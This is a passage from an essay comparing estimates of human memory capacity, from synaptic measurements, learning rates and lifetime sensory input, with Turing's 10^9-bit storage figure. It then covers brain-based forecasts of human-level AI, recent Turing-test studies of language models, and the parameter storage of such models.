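A study of rats shows why synaptic measurements shouldn't be treated as direct measures of knowledge. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* measured, in bits, how varied the synapses of hippocampal neurons were before and after training. The figure, scaled up to all such neurons in the upper part of the rat hippocampus, rose from 5.2 million to 42.1 million bits within ten minutes of training. If all the increase were knowledge, the rats would have learned about three times as much as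 an English speaker learns about the language in 18 years.

#### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister studied retained information differently, by asking how fast a person can take it in. They reviewed measurements from more than half a century and found that people perform most tasks at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, types ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the preceding text makes it easy to guess. Memory contests give similar rates. One champion memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack can be in about 2^226 different orders, so the champion took in 226 bits, or about 18 a second.

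At 10 bits a second, 80 years of 16-hour days give:

10 bits × 57,600 seconds × 365 days × 80 years ≈ 1.7 × 10^10 bits

This is a ceiling for someone who learns at full speed all day and never forgets anything. It is approximate, because a few activities in Zheng and Meister's survey are faster. Reading reaches 45 bits a second, which would raise the ceiling to about 7.6 × 10^10 bits. But people forget most of what they read, and the card champion had to remember the pack for only five minutes.

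The rate is also relevant to Turing's claim about vision. If a person can take in only about 10 bits a second through any sense, a minute spent looking at a landscape leaves no more in memory than a minute of conversation.

The main doubt is whether the brain also stores things that these tasks do not reveal. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only information that affects the outcome of a task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same, so the difference isn't counted. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so their brains could have learned at most log2 (180/40), or about 2 bits, from this restriction. The example shows that a widespread change in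 the brain can carry very little information, though not that every unconscious change is like this. Zheng and Meister accept that some experience might bypass the limit, but they know of no convincing proposal for how.

They also allowed for inherited information. The genome could specify at most 6 × 10^9 bits about the brain, which doesn't change the order of magnitude. They concluded that the brain's synapses could represent about 10,000 times more information than they ever need to. Such a large surplus would fit Jefferson's 1949 observation that people keep their memories after losing part of the brain.

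### Lifetime input

The highest estimate comes from von Neumann, in a book published in 1958, the year after his death. He supposed that each of 10^10 nerve cells receives 14 distinct impressions a second, worth one bit each, and took a life of 60 years to be about 2 × 10^9 seconds:

14 bits × 10^10 cells × 2 × 10^9 seconds = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

Von Neumann presented this as the memory capacity a person would need. That claim depended on his assumption that the nervous system never truly forgets. He thought an impression might leave the centre of attention, but the brain did not erase it. He said there was some evidence for this but did not describe it.

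The calculation also treats every neuron as if it were a sense organ. Most neurons receive their signals from other neurons, so it counts much of the same information many times. Measurements of the eye give a smaller total. According to Zheng and Meister, the cells that detect colour in one eye can transmit a combined 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second or so, but the retina compresses this to 10^8 or less before it enters the optic nerve. Over 80 years of 16-hour days, one optic nerve could therefore deliver up to 1.7 × 10^17 bits.

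The brain can't store all of that input in the sizes of its synapses. Even with 10^15 synapses, each would have to store 170 bits to hold the input from that one nerve, or 280,000 bits to hold von Neumann's total. Bartol and colleagues measured 4.7 bits per synapse. The brain must discard or compress nearly everything that reaches it, so lifetime input is a poor guide to how much memory a person has or a machine would need.

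Turing's definition of storage capacity corresponds to physical capacity. By that measure, the evidence supports the high end of his range. The low estimates he preferred are much closer to the amount a person could learn in a lifetime.

| What the figure measures | Binary digits | Compared with 10^10 to 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| What a speaker learns about English | 1.25 × 10^7 | 1/800 of the low end |
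| Long-term memory, from Landauer's tests | 10^9 | a tenth of the low end |
| Intake at 10 bits a second for 80 years | 1.7 × 10^10 | just above the low end |
| Physical capacity, from synapse sizes | 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 | half to five times the high end |
| Input through one optic nerve for 80 years | up to 1.7 × 10^17 | up to 170 times the high end |
| Lifetime input, from von Neumann | 2.8 × 10^20 | 280,000 times the high end |

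## The estimate in forecasts of human-level AI

A brain-based forecast predicts when AI will match people by asking when computers will match some measured quantity of the brain. The forecaster estimates how much of that quantity the brain has, B, and how much a computer of a given price has today, C. If the computer's amount doubles every d years, the two will be equal after:

d × log2(B ÷ C) years

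The forecaster then assumes that suitable software will arrive at about the same time. Because the date depends on the logarithm of B, an error of a factor of two in B moves the date by only one doubling period. But estimates of B differ by far more. The range Turing reported spans 16.6 doublings, so at one doubling every two years its two ends give dates 33 years apart.

Turing's prediction has part of this form, since he compared a storage requirement with estimates for the brain and gave a date. But he set the requirement at a tenth of the lowest brain estimate, because he wanted a machine that could converse, which did not need to equal a brain. He also used no growth rate for hardware. Getting from the Manchester computer's 174,380 bits to 10^9 takes about 12.5 doublings, or one every four years for fifty years, and he expected engineers to manage it. Turing called the problem "mainly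 one of programming", and he used the fifty years in his arithmetic only as the time available to his sixty programmers. Most later forecasters instead treated hardware as the limiting factor.

### From storage to speed

I. J. Good, for whom Turing had estimated the number of neurons in 1948, made his own forecast in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), which does not mention Turing. He put the brain at 10^10 neurons, half of them in the cortex. He thought this large number made early success less likely, but he also expected electronic units to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years.

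In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good explained why storage was no longer the main worry. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine could already store that many without much difficulty. At ten words each, in the five-bit code Turing used, ten million statements would take about 3 × 10^9 bits, three times Turing's figure for the imitation game. Good was much more impressed by the brain's ability to recall the right item among millions. He thought a machine would need a huge number of parts working at once to do the same.

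Good also saw that a better-designed machine would need fewer components. He wrote that a well-designed machine of 10^9 components might learn to surpass any human intellect, while a careless design might need 10^13. The first number is the same as Turing's, but it is a number of components rather than bits, and Turing is not in the paper's list of references. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the century.

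Forecasters also stopped using storage because it became cheap and because nobody knew what a memory in the brain consisted of. Researchers could at least count synapses, measure how often neurons fire, and multiply the two to get a rate of operations.

Robotics researcher Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the brain's speed rather than its memory. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that the brain performs 10^13 calculations a second, and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Ten years later, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he raised the estimate to 10^14. He started from the retina, which detects edges and motion in what the eye sees. Computer programs that did similar work needed about 10^9 instructions a second, and he multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina. This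 assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation for its size as the retina does. He also estimated the brain's memory at 8 × 10^14 bits, close to the top of the range Turing reported.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that copying a brain in software would take about 10^18 operations a second if simulating the firing of neurons is detailed enough, and 10^22 if the copy must also include electrical activity within each neuron. Joseph Carlsmith's question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) was closer to Turing's, because he asked only what it would take to match the brain's performance at tasks. He thought 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. He also warned that having the hardware would not be enough without the right software.

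Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, addressed that gap by estimating the computation needed to train a machine. One comparison was with a human upbringing. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs 10^24 operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Another was with all the computation that nervous systems have performed during evolution, which she put at around 10^41 operations. Weighting several such comparisons, she arrived at a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Her approach has more in common with Turing's child machine than with his 10^9 bits, because it also treats education as the main part of the work.

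### An objection to measuring the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that a measurement of one is almost useless for predicting what the other will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can be supplied with 20 watts. The computation required also changes as researchers find better methods, so there is no fixed amount for hardware to reach. For example, supercomputers passed the 10^13 calculations a second in Moravec's 1988 forecast well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

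Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation for which Cotra wrote her report, replied that he used her figures to set bounds, not to pick a year. If an enormous amount of training, on the scale of evolution, would probably be enough to produce human-level AI even with crude methods, then the year when someone can afford it is a rough latest date, because better methods can only make the date earlier. This is a reasonable defence of an outer limit, but it gives little help in judging whether to expect AI in ten years or forty.

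Turing also used the brain as an upper bound. He assumed that a machine would need no more storage than a person uses for conversation, and guessed how much that was. Yudkowsky's point about methods still applies, because how much storage conversation requires depends on the programme, and Turing didn't have a programme.

### Storage and date

The Cray-2, a supercomputer of 1985, could have two gigabytes of main memory, 16 times the 10^9 bits Turing said programmers would need. Ordinary personal computers reached 10^9 bits of main memory at about the turn of the century, almost exactly when he said programmers would need it.

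In his 1999 lecture, Jim Gray called Turing's forecast of the technology astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic, and his forecast of machine intelligence optimistic. Gray himself expected a machine to pass the test within another 50 years, because computers were approaching the storage and processing power of simple brains. The connection with Turing is explicit, since Gray had just quoted Turing's storage estimate, though he misstated the numbers.

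No machine played the game well in 2000. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a scripted chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had convinced a third of the judges at an event in London. A third is just over the 30 per cent in Turing's prediction, but there were only about 30 judges, and many people thought the character excused poor answers.

Jones and Bergen (2026) provide much better evidence in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, whose first results appeared as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. Some of the language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received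 a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
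| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did no better than chance, and both models with a persona met that standard. Turing predicted only that interrogators would be wrong in at least 30 per cent of games. By that measure, GPT-4.5 and Llama succeeded overall even without the persona, though not against the undergraduates. A drawback of the lower standard is that ELIZA came within three points of it among the online participants.

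Five minutes may be too short for the test. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more literally and also ran the game in which a man imitates a woman. Only one participant mistook the machine for the human, and participants needed more than five minutes to decide. But the machine was GPT-4, an older model. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 15-minute games, in which GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent.

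Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit. They held 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes, and had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for playing a human. They had predicted that ChatGPT would fail. Judges identified the human in 17 games, chose the machine in 16 and were undecided in three. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but only two of the 23 judgements made on that basis were right. The sample is small, and the researchers helped the machine by telling it how long the human's answer was. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a true success rate of 70 per cent for the judges.

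In a harder version, the machine has to imitate a particular person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a language model access to ten years of one author's messages and asked that author's friends and colleagues to judge. The judges preferred the model to a friend impersonating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author to the model in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

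The fifty-year prediction came true about 25 years late, if one disregards Eugene Goostman. In a BBC discussion in January 1952, Max Newman asked Turing about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing gave a more cautious estimate of at least 100 years, or 2052 at the earliest. The interrogators in the recent tests could ask whatever they liked, so on a literal reading machines succeeded more than 25 years early. However, Turing may have been imagining more searching interrogators. Only 12 per cent of the five-minute games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and 61 per cent included small talk.

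As Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?*, people disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test and whether passing it shows intelligence. The dispute about intelligence does not affect the storage estimate, because Turing's figure of 10^9 bits was for playing the imitation game.

### How much does a successful machine store?

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and its standard version uses 16 bits for each:

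405 × 10^9 parameters × 16 bits ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits

This is about 6,500 times Turing's figure for the game and near the middle of the range he reported for the brain. But it is the size of the file, and the model has learned much less than the file could hold.

Two experiments suggest how much language models can store per parameter. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts and found that the models could hold about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random data, which has no patterns to exploit, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates Llama could hold between 8 × 10^11 and 1.5 × 10^12 bits, still 800 to 1,500 times Turing's figure. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model Morris and colleagues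 trained had 1.5 billion parameters.

Llama is the only model to pass these tests whose size is public. OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters its models have, though *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a way to estimate such figures from how many facts a model knows. Smaller models have done well at easier tasks. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared human group discussions with ones written by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, and picked the human discussion only 61 per cent of the time. They did worse against Llama, which takes up about 1.1 × 10^12 bits, but they read finished discussions and could not ask questions. *IMPersona* (2025) used a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, or 1.3 × 10^11 bits, and trained it to imitate individuals in three-minute chats. Its judges talked to one partner at a time, which is easier for the machine than a direct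 comparison with a human.

None of this shows that 10^9 bits is too little. A large model's success shows only that its size is enough, and nobody built Llama to find the smallest machine that could play the imitation game. Llama can write computer code and answer questions in several languages, but most of that ability is useless in five minutes of small talk, and some of it is a handicap. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games were among the most accurate when they recognised the human by what he or she did not know. The persona helped the models partly by giving them someone less knowledgeable to imitate.

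One can work out what a language model of Turing's size would hold. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in 8 bits costs no knowledge, while 4 bits reduces the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The best choice of the two is therefore 8 bits:

10^9 bits ÷ 8 bits = 125 million parameters

125 million × 2 bits of knowledge = 2.5 × 10^8 bits

That is 20 times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of what a speaker learns about English, so it leaves room for much more than the language. It is only an eighth of Turing's figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but few people could recite that much text.

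It is unclear whether a model of that size could also follow a conversation and reason about it. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters, and its output tends to lose coherence after a few sentences. This is only weak evidence against Turing's figure, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue all kinds of web pages, and developers have since learned to make small models much more capable. A fair test would be to train a model of 125 million parameters with current methods, solely for casual conversation, and enter it in the three-party game.

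### Speed and training

Turing thought computers probably didn't need to be any faster, but they had to become enormously faster for machines to learn as language models do.

Turing supposed that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a child. The Ferranti Mark I could execute somewhat under 1,000 instructions a second, so in twenty years of schooling it would have executed about 6 × 10^11. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, 60 trillion times as many. At the Ferranti's speed, that training would have taken over 10^15 years. It also used about 40 times the 10^24 operations that Cotra's comparison gives for a human upbringing.

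The machines of 1950 also could not have run such a model after someone else had trained it. Producing each word, or piece of a word, takes roughly two operations per parameter. For Llama that is 8 × 10^11 operations, or about 26 years on the Ferranti. A model small enough for Turing's 10^9 bits would still take nearly three days per word. A quarter of a million such computers running in parallel could produce a reply at normal typing speed without any of them being faster. Turing proposed no increase in speed either, but he was imagining a single computer.
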